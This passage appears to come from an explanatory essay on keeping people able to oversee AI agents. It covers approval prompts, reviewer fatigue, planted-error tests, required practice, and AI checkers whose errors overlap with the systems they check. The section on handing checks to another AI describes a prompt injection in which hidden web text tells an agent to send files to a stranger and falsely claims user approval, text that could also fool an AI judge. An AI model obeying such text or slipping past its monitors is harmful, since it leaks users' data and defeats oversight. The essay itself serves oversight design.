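The people who wrote rules had fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). They didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

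Most of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead because people approved them, not because the rules were too lax. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Those approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. It is unclear why this group approved more than the other groups did. They may have assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed some test, or felt that setting the rules had dealt with the danger. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't purely random.

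Few people made firm rules, possibly because the four categories were so broad. Spending money covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had requested, so a "never" rule would have blocked both. Private information was the only category that none of the assigned tasks needed, and it accounted for ten of the 16 "never" rules. Those 16 rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without prompting anyone. Narrower categories might encourage firmer rules, but people would have to write more of them.

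The group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions, but its 18 prompts in one sitting were too few to test two of the three versions of Turan's model, in which fatigue begins only after 25 or 50 reviews. A programmer who faces hundreds of prompts is in a different position, and an experiment would need at least that many to show how fatigue actually changes as prompts accumulate.

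### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organization needs to know how well its reviewers detect errors before it can choose a sensible number of referrals. It can measure this by planting errors in the work they review. Software testers have long inserted faults into programs to see whether their tests catch them, and airports test security screeners in a similar way.

Many airport X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the machine shows whether it was fictional. This gives screeners regular practice at finding threats and provides the airport with a record of each screener's hits and misses.

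Practice at finding planted errors may be as valuable as the record of what reviewers catch, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a follow-up two years later, Wolfe and colleagues found that people had become less willing to report targets, though they could still tell them from other objects just as well. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept them willing during the long stretches when targets were rare. If this also applies to people reviewing AI outputs, planted errors could improve detection as well as measure it, but would also lead to more false alarms.

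A checkpoint can be insecure even when its screeners score well on planted images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Planted images test whether a screener can read an X-ray, while the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint. Similarly, a person reviewing an AI agent's work may be good at spotting a planted typing error in a plan but not know what to do when the agent starts deleting files.

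Tests with planted errors also need a lot of cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 40%, an employer would need about 100 planted errors before the fall and 100 after it. Someone who reviews 20 outputs a day, with one planted error in every 50, would take a year to see the first hundred. Pooling results across a team is faster but doesn't show which reviewer is struggling. Including more correct outputs also helps. Gan and Gan calculate that, when false alarms are rare, going from 100 to 400 correct outputs in a test with 100 errors cuts the uncertainty about reviewers' sensitivity by roughly a third.

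Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good score. A reviewer who learns what planted errors look like can find all of them and still miss the real ones. The safest design is to plant copies of errors the system has made, prevent them from taking effect, and keep the results out of decisions about pay.

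### Required practice

Some regulators don't wait for a test to reveal that skill has faded. Gan and Gan describe two American rules:

- A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. One who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.
- An airline pilot may not fly passengers without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

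The reactor rule amounts to 56 to 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. If a company applied it to code reviewers, they would work without the automated checker for roughly half a day a week.

Both rules are easy to enforce because they count activity, but that also means they leave a lot unmeasured. A pilot could satisfy the second one while the autopilot flew nearly everything between takeoff and landing. Three landings give a pilot little practice in the thinking that manual flight requires, which seems to fade more than control of the aircraft. The 2016 audit of the Federal Aviation Administration also found no process to ensure that pilots stay proficient at flying by hand. An operator can likewise spend 56 hours at the controls of a reactor that never does anything unusual.

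Nuclear regulation partly makes up for this by also requiring operators to take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements come closer to measuring the ability that matters, which is recognizing and responding to a fault that almost never happens.

Gan and Gan propose adapting all of this to people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the standard. The minimum would depend on how many errors the organization needs people to catch, rather than being a round number of hours. In their example, staff who catch half of all errors unaided would need about 3.4 times as much skill, on the paper's scale, to catch 90% with the same number of false alarms.

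The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but has no equivalent of these rules, and Article 26 doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once the AI does the routine work. Nobody has shown that required practice would preserve the ability to check AI outputs in particular, and practice takes time away from production. Such a rule therefore makes most sense where people would have to take over quickly from an AI that failed.

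### Handing the checks to another AI

If people tire and lose practice, another AI could do the checking. Its main advantage is that it reads the two-hundredth command as carefully as the first. Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted commands than people did, and a company can run such a checker on every action at little cost.

The main risk is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because of correlated blind spots. Their economic model doesn't measure how large the overlap is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured it in more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options,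 models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A second check can lose much of its value when both checkers miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If each misses half of the errors that the other misses, 5% get through. The second checker still halves the number of errors that get through, but a company that assumed independence would see five times as many as it expected.

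A checker and a worker can also fail together because they read the same material. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that tells an agent to send files to a stranger and includes a false claim that the user has approved it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate its AI judge. A designer can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed command, but the judge then lacks some of the context it needs to decide whether the command is reasonable. Similarly, a human reviewer who looks up an answer in the same faulty manual that the AI used will confirm the mistake.

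Gan and Gan's version of signal detection theory gives a way to find out how much people and a checker add to each other. The method is to measure the sensitivity of the people alone, the checker alone and the two together. If their evidence is independent, the squares add up:

(sensitivity together)² = (people's sensitivity)² + (checker's sensitivity)².

In their example, the people have a sensitivity of 1.645 and the checker 2.5, so together they should reach 2.99. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the people alone would catch 50% of errors, the checker alone 80%, and the two together 91%. If a test showed that they caught only 83% together, the people would be adding very little. They might be missing the same errors as the checker, or they might have stopped looking and deferred to it. A checker that reports only pass or fail would also account for part of the gap, because it gives people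 less information than a graded score would.

Even an excellent checker leaves some judgments to people, including what the user wants. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may change the database, and a better model can't recover a preference the user never expressed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. The paper goes too far in treating human approval as the only foundation that works in practice. In April 2026 it found no product that trusted an AI alone to decide whether an action was safe, but in August Claude Code made a classifier its default reviewer. People can say what they want without inspecting every command, but they need to notice when the agent has misunderstood them.

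People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, when to stop using the system, and whether the checker still works. A checker can get worse without any visible failure, for example because the company has started writing a kind of software that the checker handles badly. Gan and Gan recommend testing it regularly on new cases from current work. Those cases need correct answers from a source that doesn't share the checker's errors, which in many fields still means an expert who can do the work unaided. If the company gets the answers from a similar AI, the test will mark any mistakes the two AIs share as correct.
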